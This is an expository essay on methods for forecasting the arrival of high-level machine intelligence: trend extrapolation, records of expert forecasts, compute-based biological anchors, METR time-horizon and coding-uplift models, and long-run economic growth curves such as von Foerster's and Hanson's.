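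AI improves much faster than solar modules, but fast progress makes dates more certain only up to a point. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also noisier, with the noise, K, equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the drift. The date error depends on K divided by the drift, which under this rule falls only from 0.96 to 0.80 as the drift rises from 0.10 to 0.50. Fast progress helps mainly by bringing the target closer, which leaves fewer years of shocks before it is reached.

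The ratio was about 0.5 for transistors and 1 for DNA sequencing. If an AI measure behaves like one of these, with seven years of data and correlated shocks, the predicted date for a target three years away has an error of roughly 1.3 to 2.6 years. That is precise enough to be useful, but not to distinguish 2028 from 2030 with any confidence. This estimate assumes that the forecaster has picked the right target and that the drift is constant, but the doubling times from METR's data already differ by a factor of two depending on the starting year.

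### How expert forecasts have scored

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau et al., 2013) compared forecasts made by different methods. Of nine attributes, only the method and the distance into the future had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates. Expert forecasts had the highest share of predicted events that happened, so experts seem to be better at judging whether something will happen than when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.

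Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the predicted year was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that year. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 succeeded if the event happened between 2014 and 2026. About 38% or 39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for 11 years or more did.

The drop is surprising because the allowed window grows in proportion to how far ahead the forecast is, while the error in Farmer and Lafond's formula grows more slowly. Distant forecasts should therefore pass more often than near ones, so something besides accumulated noise must have caused the drop. Perhaps many of the distant events never happened, which extending a curve to its target doesn't account for.

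*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much better result, an average score of 0.76 for 81 forecasts made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020. The sources included a think tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, and could give partial credit. A technology counted as existing if there was a tested prototype, a product on sale or an experimental system in use.

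This doesn't mean that military writers predict dates five times better than other people, because Kott and Perconti asked whether a technology existed by 2020. They counted a technology that had arrived 15 years early as a success, while Fye and colleagues would have counted it as a failure. Kott and Perconti also left out vague statements, treated hedged ones as definite predictions, and didn't count important technologies that the writers had failed to foresee. The score suggests that informed people can list many of the technologies that will exist in 25 years, without knowing when each will arrive or what they have left out.

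Information technology was easier to predict than physical technology. Forecasts about sensing, communication, command and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, armor and vehicles. Richard Albright had found a similar gap when he reviewed 100 forecasts for the year 2000 that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. Eight judges rated about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications as correct, but fewer than half in other fields. For example, Kahn and Wiener correctly predicted that businesses would use computers widely, but their forecast of human hibernation was wrong. Albright argued that long-range forecasts of computing were possible because its cost and capability were already following steady trends in 1967. That is encouraging for forecasts of AI software, but HLMI also requires machines that can do physical work, and past forecasts about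 physical technology were less accurate.

Overall, the judges rated about 45% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts as accurate. Kahn and Wiener never gave a probability for each forecast, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, inferred from their wording that they had probably expected 90% to 95% to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident.

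In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for lessons in past reviews of forecasts, including those by Fye and colleagues, Kott and Perconti, and Albright, and found little to rely on. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and reviewers rarely had a simple baseline for comparison, so a high score may only mean that the forecasts were easy. Many forecasts were also too vague to score. For example, it is unclear whether a chess computer would satisfy a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000.

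Energy costs allow a cleaner comparison because they are numbers and forecasters gave ranges. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked earlier forecasts against 2019 costs in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. The trend models came closer than the experts, and their ranges captured the observed costs better. Yet both methods predicted too little progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues suspect that government policy and market forces had changed the energy sector, so the old rate of improvement no longer applied. For 2030, the experts again gave narrower ranges than the models. This is worrying because experts are often seriously overconfident about technology, as Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*.

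Farmer and Lafond found a slight error in the other direction, with progress a little slower than forecast at the longest horizons. Forecasters have no general rule for correcting an AI trend by moving every date later or earlier.

### What carries over to AI

A cost forecast can be useful without predicting when a milestone will be reached, since someone planning a power station can use any predicted price. The nearest thing to an arrival date in Farmer and Lafond's work is the date when one technology becomes cheaper than another. If a rival costs a third as much as solar modules and its price stays flat, solar modules would match that price in about 11 years at a drift of 0.10. The target is clear because both prices are in the same unit. A similar calculation could work for a single job that both a machine and a person can do, since HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than people. But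 no existing measure puts all human work on one scale, and the backtests involved no uncertainty about the target itself.

The backtests also favor technologies that succeeded. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten years of unbroken cost and production data, which a product that failed early wouldn't have. Farmer and Lafond removed 13 technologies without significant improvement, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. They chose which to remove using the complete records, but a forecaster halfway through one of those records might have extended a promising early trend that later stalled. The published errors are therefore probably too small for someone choosing a trend to follow today. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they repeated their test on random halves of the sample, but that can't reveal a bias shared by the whole sample.

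Measures of AI progress go through a similar selection. Benchmarks on which models stop improving get little attention, while those that show clean exponential growth become the basis of forecasts. This selection makes progress look more regular than it would on a measure chosen in advance, though the exponential growth may still be real.

### Trends that depend on growing inputs

Moore's law is the most famous example of a steady trend, but maintaining it has taken more and more researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Across a broad range of other cases, they also found that each researcher achieved less over time and that exponential growth continued because the number of researchers kept rising. If the semiconductor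 industry had kept its research workforce constant, growth in chip density would have slowed long ago.

AI depends on growing inputs too, above all on computing power. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in computing power one of the more trustworthy bases for AI forecasts, because they follow from the economics of hardware. But these trends also depend on how much companies are willing and able to spend, and spending can't grow faster than the economy forever.

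Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to METR's trend. In their model, the time horizon depends on the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing power, and new ideas may get harder to find. When computing power grows steadily, the efficiency of algorithms settles into growth at a proportional rate. If the time horizon also rises as a fixed power of the two combined, then:

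future growth of time horizon = past growth of time horizon × (future growth of computing power ÷ past growth of computing power)

If computing power grows at half its former rate, a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending plans, in which growth slows after about 2028. The projected date for a one-month time horizon at 50% success moved from 2029 to 2033, and the delay at 80% success was seven years. Higher targets have longer delays because more of the wait falls in the slow period. A spending slowdown is therefore a bigger risk to forecasts that extend the trend to HLMI than to forecasts of next year's models.

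The evidence for this proportional rule is suggestive but limited. In the main series, from OpenAI, computing power and time horizon both grew exponentially from about 2019 to 2025. Because they rose together, it is hard to tell which one drives the other, the same problem as in the comparison of Moore's and Wright's laws. Whitfill and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which used the same algorithms at every size. Time horizon rose with computing power at a similar rate in both families, though it leveled off somewhat for the largest models.

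The projected dates are already outdated. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, a one-month horizon would arrive in 2027, before the planned slowdown. METR's later data also cast doubt on the assumption that the horizon grows at a constant rate. If growth in computing power didn't speed up to match, something else has been contributing to the horizon's growth. Whitfill and colleagues assume that research labor, human or AI, can't make up for a shortage of computing power. If it can, the delays they project would be shorter.

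The warning still applies to higher targets. A forecast that extends an AI trend into the 2030s should include the spending and computing power the trend would require, so that readers can judge whether anyone will provide them.

### The case against technological inevitability

Some critics reject the idea that technology follows a path that can be extrapolated from past trends. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society are mostly disagreements about history, which technical expertise can't settle. Forecasters have to choose how far back to look and what shape progress will take, and different choices produce different forecasts. Those who think transformation is inevitable therefore need strong arguments for their view.

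In the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams generalized the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to human thought. He expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The coal figures were real, but Adams mistakenly treated a trend in one industry as a law about everything else.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a more careful version of the argument. He accepts that every individual technology levels off, but holds that a new one takes over each time, so that progress as a whole stays exponential. On this basis he expects humans and AI to merge in the mid-2040s. The weak point is the assumption that a new technology will always take over. Past replacements are evidence that another may come, but they don't guarantee that it will, or that it will come on time.

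The backtests partly answer this criticism. Farmer and Lafond predicted costs without knowing how engineers would reduce them, so ignorance of the mechanism doesn't by itself invalidate a trend forecast. In 1983 the writer Vernor Vinge made a much stronger claim, that people could be surer of a technological singularity than of the processes that would produce it. No backtest supports this claim, and Farmer and Lafond's forecasts reached at most 20 years ahead, for one measured quantity at a time, with wide error ranges.

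Fisher and Severini's objection is therefore strong against claims of inevitability but weaker against forecasts that give probabilities. They call the more modest position "weak transformationalism" and cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that radical change depends on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. A forecaster can assign a probability to each condition and revise it.

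They also point out that belief in inevitability puts companies and governments under pressure to develop the technology first. In AI, that pressure helps drive spending on the computing power behind the trend. Investors who expect rapid progress fund it, and the resulting progress supports their expectations. If investors lost confidence, spending could fall and progress could slow, even without a technical obstacle.

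## Deciding what level counts as high-level machine intelligence

Even if a trend continues for decades, forecasters can't use it to predict when high-level machine intelligence will arrive until they decide what level counts as arrival. They have used the computing power of a human brain, the computing power needed to train a machine with similar abilities, and, more recently, the point where AI speeds up programmers by some large factor.

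### Computers as powerful as a brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec expected human-level machines to arrive at about the same time as computers that could match the brain's processing power. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates that power by starting with the retina, whose job scientists understood well. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so matching it would take 100 trillion instructions per second.

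This figure had risen since the early 1970s, when Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled starting with one trillion operations per second by comparing switching in the brain with switching in circuits. Scaling up the retina method by the number of neurons gave ten trillion in the 1980s, and scaling it up by volume gave 100 trillion in the 1990s. Moravec had found in 1974 that the cost of a transistor was falling a hundredfold every decade. At that pace, a hundredfold increase in the estimate delays the predicted date by ten years.

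*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) reports that Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* predicted strong AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach ten trillion operations per second. Supercomputers reached that speed early, without producing strong AI. By Moravec's account, several had passed it by the early 2000s, though none was available for robotics.

Moravec's partial explanation was that nobody would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. Humanlike machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. This cost condition brings his forecast closer to a forecast of HLMI. Kurzweil made a similar forecast in 2001. He estimated the brain's speed at 20 quadrillion operations per second, much higher than Moravec's estimate, and expected a $1,000 computer to reach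 it in 2023.

Moravec's price forecast was fairly accurate. Grace (2015) estimated that a billion operations per second cost about $3, compared with about $1 on Moravec's graph, and judged the two fairly consistent. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card launched in 2022 for about $1,600, does roughly 80 trillion standard arithmetic operations per second. That is about 50 trillion per $1,000, half of Moravec's figure for the brain and about one four-hundredth of Kurzweil's. The two brain estimates differ by a factor of 200, a gap that computers would take about 15 years to cover if their performance per dollar doubled every two years.

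Moravec extrapolated a trend over 25 years very accurately, but still couldn't predict when human-level machines would arrive. A home computer with roughly the power he thought necessary can't do every job that a person can. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought in the 1970s that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy was probably wrong about the computers of the 1970s, but right that hardware alone was not enough.

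### Cotra's biological anchors

Modern AI systems need far more computation to train than to run for a moment. Cotra therefore asked in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That milestone depends on impact, so a model could reach it without being able to do every task.

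Epoch AI explains the calculation in detail. It begins with the amount of computation that training would take with the methods of 2020, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Nobody knew this number, so Cotra used six comparisons with biology, called anchors:

- The lifetime anchor counts the computation a human brain does from birth to age 32.
- The evolution anchor counts the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. It treats the average ancestor as a nematode worm and assumes about 10^21 of them alive at any time.
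- The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.
- Three neural network anchors assume a model that does about as much computation per second of experience as the brain does, with as many parameters as is typical for a network of that kind.

For the genome and neural network anchors, Cotra had to estimate the amount of training as well:

training computation = computation per second of experience × number of training examples × seconds of experience per example

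The number of examples rises with the number of parameters. The last term is the "effective horizon length", which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. It could be a second for predicting the next word, or years for running a company. Cotra considered it the largest source of uncertainty and used three ranges: up to 1,000 seconds (17 minutes), up to a million seconds (12 days) and up to a billion seconds (32 years). It is different from METR's time horizon, despite the similar name.

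Cotra then estimated how fast developers would close the gap. Better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years, until it had fallen about a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the richest country's GDP.

If better algorithms also halve the compute required every two and a half years, the three trends add up to 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.3 doublings a year, or about 2.5-fold annual growth. The largest training run in 2020, for GPT-3, took about 10^23 FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10^34 FLOP, or 38 doublings more, which would take 29 years at this rate. The table repeats this rough calculation for every anchor.

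| Anchor | FLOP required (median) | Weight | Rough date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2033 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% | 2043 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2046 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2049 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% | 2056 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2066 |

The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low. Cotra's full model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and she rounded the median to 2050. The rough dates are close to hers partly by luck, because they leave out the faster spending growth before 2025 and the later limits on prices and budgets.

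Thirteen powers of ten separate the lowest anchor from the highest, yet the dates are only 33 years apart.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky thought the approach was mistaken and that better anchors couldn't fix it. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much hardware AI requires at a given level of knowledge. Only the first can be read off a graph. Moravec and Cotra used the brain to estimate the third, but an AI may use computation so differently from a brain that we can learn almost nothing from the comparison.

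Yudkowsky used electrical power as an analogy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that this is silly because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how brains and future AIs use computation, but Yudkowsky argued that this ignorance is no reason to expect them to need matching amounts of it.

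He also thought that estimates based on today's methods would tend to be too high, because as knowledge accumulates, researchers find ways to build AI with less computation. Cotra had allowed for this by assuming that better algorithms steadily halve the computation required. Yudkowsky applied that assumption to the past and found it implied that the techniques of 2006 could reproduce anything AI did in 2021 if given about 50 times more computing power. He found this absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with more than a few layers.

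Finally, he brought up Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasts always put strong AI 30 years away. Cotra's 2020 report had a median of 2050.

Defenders of the report answered that it can set a rough upper bound even if it can't pinpoint a date. As Epoch AI notes, training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force way to build transformative AI, so the date when it becomes affordable can serve as a soft upper bound, since a cheaper method would make AI arrive sooner. Yudkowsky doubted that the brute-force route would work at all, in which case it sets no upper bound. Platt's law is also weaker than it looks, because if transformative AI arrives around 2030, the people who said "30 years" in 2000 were right.

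The reply about limits seems sound, but it makes the report less useful, because an upper bound of 2050 is equally consistent with arrival in 2030 and in 2045. Cotra used 2050 as a central estimate because she thought the model ignored both bottlenecks such as regulation, which could delay early arrivals, and new approaches, which could bring late ones forward.

### Which inputs were wrong

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* revisited the forecast in February 2026, comparing predicted and actual growth in effective compute. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that employed Cotra, defines effective compute as physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Cotra and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, had expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold.

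They had come close on spending and hardware prices but missed badly on algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year when Cotra had expected about 30%. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a system nobody has built. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard, new tasks than on easy, old ones. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

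A rough calculation shows how much each error mattered. From 10^23 FLOP in 2020 to the medium-horizon anchor:

| Algorithms improve by | Effective compute grows by | Rough date |
|---|---|---|
| 30% a year (Cotra's assumption) | 3.6× a year | 2041 |
| 68% a year (the image study, unadjusted) | 4.7× a year | 2037 |
| 200% a year | 8.3× a year | 2032 |
| 200% a year, with the other inputs also corrected | 10.7× a year | 2031 |

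The top row is earlier than 2049 because it uses a constant growth rate of 3.6-fold, whereas Cotra expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025. Correcting only the input for algorithms removes nine of the ten years. Yudkowsky's test against the techniques of 2006 therefore identified the weakest input, but he concluded more broadly that the method was worthless.

Astral Codex Ten also argues that the anchors hardly mattered, since the extreme ones cancel out and using only the most plausible anchor gives almost the same answer. They matter even less with faster growth. Growth of 10.7-fold a year narrows the range from 13 years to five, with the short, medium and long-horizon anchors giving 2029, 2031 and 2034.

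That goes too far in one respect. The review cites a 2025 recalculation by John Crox, who updated Davidson's model and got a date of about 2030. Faster growth in spending and algorithms moved the model's date only to late 2034. The remaining several years came from cutting the training requirement by a factor of 5,000, from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, on the grounds that AI systems could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

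The revised date agrees with what other forecasters now expect, but that doesn't confirm the anchors either, because nobody has yet observed the arrival of high-level machine intelligence. Only the lowest anchor, 10^28 FLOP, can be checked so far. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, it passed that level in about 2025 and is now close to 10^30, but AI hasn't yet had an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. At that rate, effective compute would reach the next anchor, 10^32, in about two years.

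In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised the chance of transformative AI by 2050 to 60% and gave a 35% chance by 2036. The reasons included surprisingly fast progress and a lower bar for what counts as transformative. Readers who attribute the whole change to faster progress will overestimate how much Cotra had learned about the speed of AI.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure might have more or less fixed the answer in advance, and that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, some other input would have shifted to keep the date respectable. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, replied that there was only one suitable study at the time, and that even rounding its result up would have given too late a date. The reader answered that the 2022 update changed several other inputs, so there had been plenty of room to adjust.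 Neither can prove the point, but the author of a model with many uncertain inputs has many chances to stop adjusting them once the answer looks reasonable.

### Three ways to place the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project also uses effective compute, but it starts from what AI already does in companies rather than from a comparison with a brain. It asks how much further AI must go to reach the Automated Coder, the AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. The group's August 2026 model has three ways to estimate the effective compute this takes.

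The oldest approach uses METR's time horizon. A forecaster chooses the horizon an Automated Coder would have, then estimates how much effective compute it would take to reach it. Lifland and colleagues doubted that any finite horizon fits the milestone. They also found that forecasters disagreed about how sharply the trend would bend upward, which could change the predicted date enormously.

Another way is to use revenue. The group fitted a curve relating the leading AI company's yearly revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points. They then guessed how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power the company devotes to customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years,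 but the group assumed it was now growing more slowly, at five- to sevenfold a year.

The group prefers the third option, coding uplift. The full model estimates how much coding people and AI agents get done together at each level of ability. Its settings include today's uplift and how much coding tasks vary in difficulty. If AI can do most tasks long before it can do the last few, uplift rises slowly near the end. The forecaster enters how fast uplift is growing now. The model then calculates the level at which AI could do every coding task without people, and the uplift at that point, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess that uplift.

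This is an improvement because the required level follows from the definition of the milestone. If AI does nearly all of a company's coding, uplift must be large, and its exact value hardly changes the forecast date. The group also expects uplift minus one to stay closer to an exponential than the time horizon does.

The starting point then becomes the weak point of the calculation, since nobody knows what uplift is today. Kokotajlo estimates 2, but other estimates vary widely. METR had measured between 1.04 and 1.2, and thought this was too low because programmers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole. Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey, which is probably too high. The table uses Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time and finish line of 20,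 and changes only the starting point.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings of uplift minus one | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |

The growth rate is just as uncertain. In the Anthropic surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. After correcting for an unusually strong new model, the group got a doubling time of three and a half months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. Exaggeration by employees doesn't distort the estimated growth rate if it is always by the same proportion, but it makes growth look faster if their enthusiasm is growing along with the models.

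### How much the agreement proves

With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave similar dates. He was struck by this and became somewhat more confident, because he had guessed the inputs before calculating the dates. Lifland and colleagues called the agreement "somewhat encouraging".

Agreement is strong evidence when the errors are independent. Suppose each method has a typical error of two years. Then:

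error of the average = error of one method × √((1 + 2 × correlation) ÷ 3)

The average of three methods has an error of about 14 months if their errors are unrelated, but more than 22 months if the correlation between their errors is 0.8. In that case, the second and third methods add very little.

There are good reasons to expect a high correlation between the three methods. All three use the same model of how effective compute will grow, so if a shortage of chips slows that growth, they will all give dates that are too early. They also share an author, and someone who expects the Automated Coder in 2028 has a sense of which time horizon, revenue and uplift would fit that date, even without doing the arithmetic. The group admits that it may have been unconsciously biased toward its existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs for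 it.

The revenue method shows how much freedom there is in choosing the level. To match the uplift method's date of May 2028, with revenue growing five- to sevenfold a year, Kokotajlo would have to assume that the leading company will earn roughly 17 to 31 times as much by then. Perhaps it will, but it is hard to see what would rule out setting the level at a fivefold increase, which would take only 11 months at sixfold annual growth.

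Comparing the forecasters is more informative. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Their medians spanned more than two years, even though they work together and use the same model. Part of the gap comes from adjustments outside the model. Lifland allowed for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data, and Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of arrival by January 2030 to 60% because it seemed too confident. Still, the results seem to depend more on who chooses the inputs than on which method is used. The agreement between methods would be stronger evidence if a different person had chosen the inputs for each method without seeing the other results.

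The group moved its dates earlier again in November, mainly because of evidence that AI was already speeding up one company's research.

### From a 16-hour horizon to a year of work

METR's measurements allow a simpler test of how much the chosen level matters. Suppose the best AI has a time horizon of 16 hours, about where the leading model stood in May 2026, and a forecaster defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon must grow 125-fold, or double about seven times. That would take about two years at 105 days per doubling, which is close to the recent pace, or four years at seven months per doubling, as in METR's original trend.

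| Finish line | Doublings | Wait at 105 days each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 1.0 years | 2.0 years |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 2.0 years | 4.1 years |
| Three years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 12.3 | 3.5 years | 7.2 years |

Raising the required task length from one year to three delays the predicted arrival by less than six months at the fast pace and 11 months at the slow one. Forecasters' thresholds have differed by more than this. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used one-month tasks as the point where AI research might start to speed up substantially. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo had set the threshold for the Automated Coder at three years before lowering it to one. Going from one month to three years is a 36-fold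 increase, which adds a year and a half at the fast pace and three years at the slow one.

The required success rate matters as much as the length of the task. The 16-hour figure is for 50% success, but both of those forecasts require 80%. On METR's curve with a steepness of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so the starting point falls from 16 hours to four. That adds two doublings, more than tripling the required task length would. Requiring 99% success would add 6.6 doublings and nearly double the wait for one-year tasks. Forecasts that give a task length without a success rate leave out a large part of the threshold. This matters especially for HLMI, because machines that fail at half of a surgeon's or an electrician's tasks can't do those jobs.

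These calculations also assume that some time horizon on software tasks would amount to HLMI. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that no horizon, however long, would, the trend can supply dates for only the other 80% of the probability. Faster doubling makes those dates earlier without reducing the 20%.

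## Dates drawn from the long history of economic growth

Measures of AI ability cover only a few years, and nobody has agreed on the level that would count as HLMI. Some forecasters instead use the growth of the world economy, which scholars have estimated back to the Stone Age. Output grew very slowly while people lived by hunting, faster once they farmed, and much faster after the Industrial Revolution. If growth speeds up again by a similar factor, HLMI is the most plausible cause, because it would end the shortage of human labor that limits the economy today. A date for the next speed-up would then be a rough date for HLMI.

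### The population curve that reached infinity in 2026

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. A month before that date, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) noted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that population was still finite. It is now a little over 8 billion. Von Foerster and his colleagues were probably half joking, but economists still use their equation.

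In exponential growth, the growth rate is the same at every size. Two countries that each grow 1% a year also grow 1% a year together, even if they have no contact. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought human populations were different because people communicate. A larger population has more ideas, and everyone can copy them, so the growth rate should rise with size:

growth rate = s × size^B

If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, the yearly increase is proportional to a power of size above one:

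d(size)/dt = s × size^(1 + B)

Dividing both sides by size^(1 + B) and integrating from the present gives:

size^(−B) = (present size)^(−B) − s × B × years

The right-hand side falls by the same amount every year, so it reaches zero at a definite date, and size is then infinite. Solving for that date gives:

years left = 1 / (B × present growth rate)

Growth of this kind is hyperbolic. When B is 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the next doubling takes 32 years, the following ones take 16, 8, 4 and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into 64 years.

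Von Foerster and his colleagues found a B of almost exactly 1. In their fit, population was roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026, when it would become infinite. This gives about 2.7 billion in 1958 and 179 billion in late 2025.

Population kept up with this curve for decades. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms) notes that population was still ahead in 1994. Population fell below the curve around 2000, according to *End of the world in 2026?*. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that the growth rate had peaked much earlier, at 2.1% a year in 1968, and has since halved, whereas the curve required 2.1% by 1980 and 3.7% by 2000. Anyone who checked only the size of the population would have noticed the slowdown about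 30 years late.

People had fewer children as they became richer, which doesn't fit the explanation in *End of the world in 2026?* that the curve failed because it included no limit on resources. The average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*). For most of history, better farming led to more surviving children and little change in living standards, but in the twentieth century it increasingly raised living standards. One explanation is that new technology made education more valuable, so parents invested more in fewer children.

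The original article gave the date a margin of error of only five and a half years. This margin allowed for noise in the population estimates but not for a change in how people live. It was also too narrow for the data available, because, as *End of the world in 2026?* points out, a curve that reaches infinity around 2100 also fits reasonably well.

### Hanson's periods of steady growth

The economist Robin Hanson argues that history is better described as a few long periods of exponential growth, with fairly abrupt changes between them, than as a hyperbola. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he fitted both kinds of curve to estimates of world output over two million years. The best hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004, while a sum of four exponentials had an average error of 1.8%. Hanson preferred a version with three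 exponentials and an extra parameter for how sharply each gives way to the next, which fitted slightly better than the sum of four.

| Period | Doubling time | Doublings of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years, once fully established | More than 9.2 by 2000 |

Hanson forecast the next change by assuming that it would resemble the earlier ones. The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Another step of that size would make the world economy double every one to two and a half weeks. He estimated the date by assuming that the industrial period would last as many doublings as an earlier one. He also counted the growth of animal brains before humans appeared, which went through about 16 doublings, as an earlier period.

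| What repeats from one period to the next | Dates based on earlier economies | Date based on brains |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of output, four exponentials | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| Doublings of output, preferred model | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| Doublings of the new sector while it dominates, preferred model | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

Hanson repeated the argument in 2008 with rounder numbers. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he counted nine doublings for hunting, seven for farming and ten so far for industry. By these counts, the next change was already overdue or, going by the growth of brains, due around 2075. He thought the most likely cause was machines with human-level intelligence. He reasoned that a breakthrough in farming, mining or manufacturing would affect only a small part of a rich economy, while about two-thirds of income in such an economy goes directly to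 wages.

These dates rest on very few cases. Only two economic periods have ended, and the growth of brains isn't economic growth at all. At 15 years per doubling, the difference between seven doublings and 16 is 135 years. Nor does it mean much that industry has already outlasted both earlier periods. If all three lengths came from the same distribution, the third would be the longest one time in three, and two shorter periods can't show how much longer it will last. A different method of Hanson's, based on the supply of and demand for investment, put the change about a century and a half away in Hanson (1998), *Is a singularity just around the corner?*

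Hanson backtested the models using only data up to 1900. The four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth. Its estimate of the new doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost exactly right, but it dated the transition to industry 40 years later than it did when fitted to the full data. Hanson concluded that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of growth rates, which is discouraging for a method meant to produce a date. The test also covered only growth within the industrial period, so it did not check whether the method can predict when a new period will begin.

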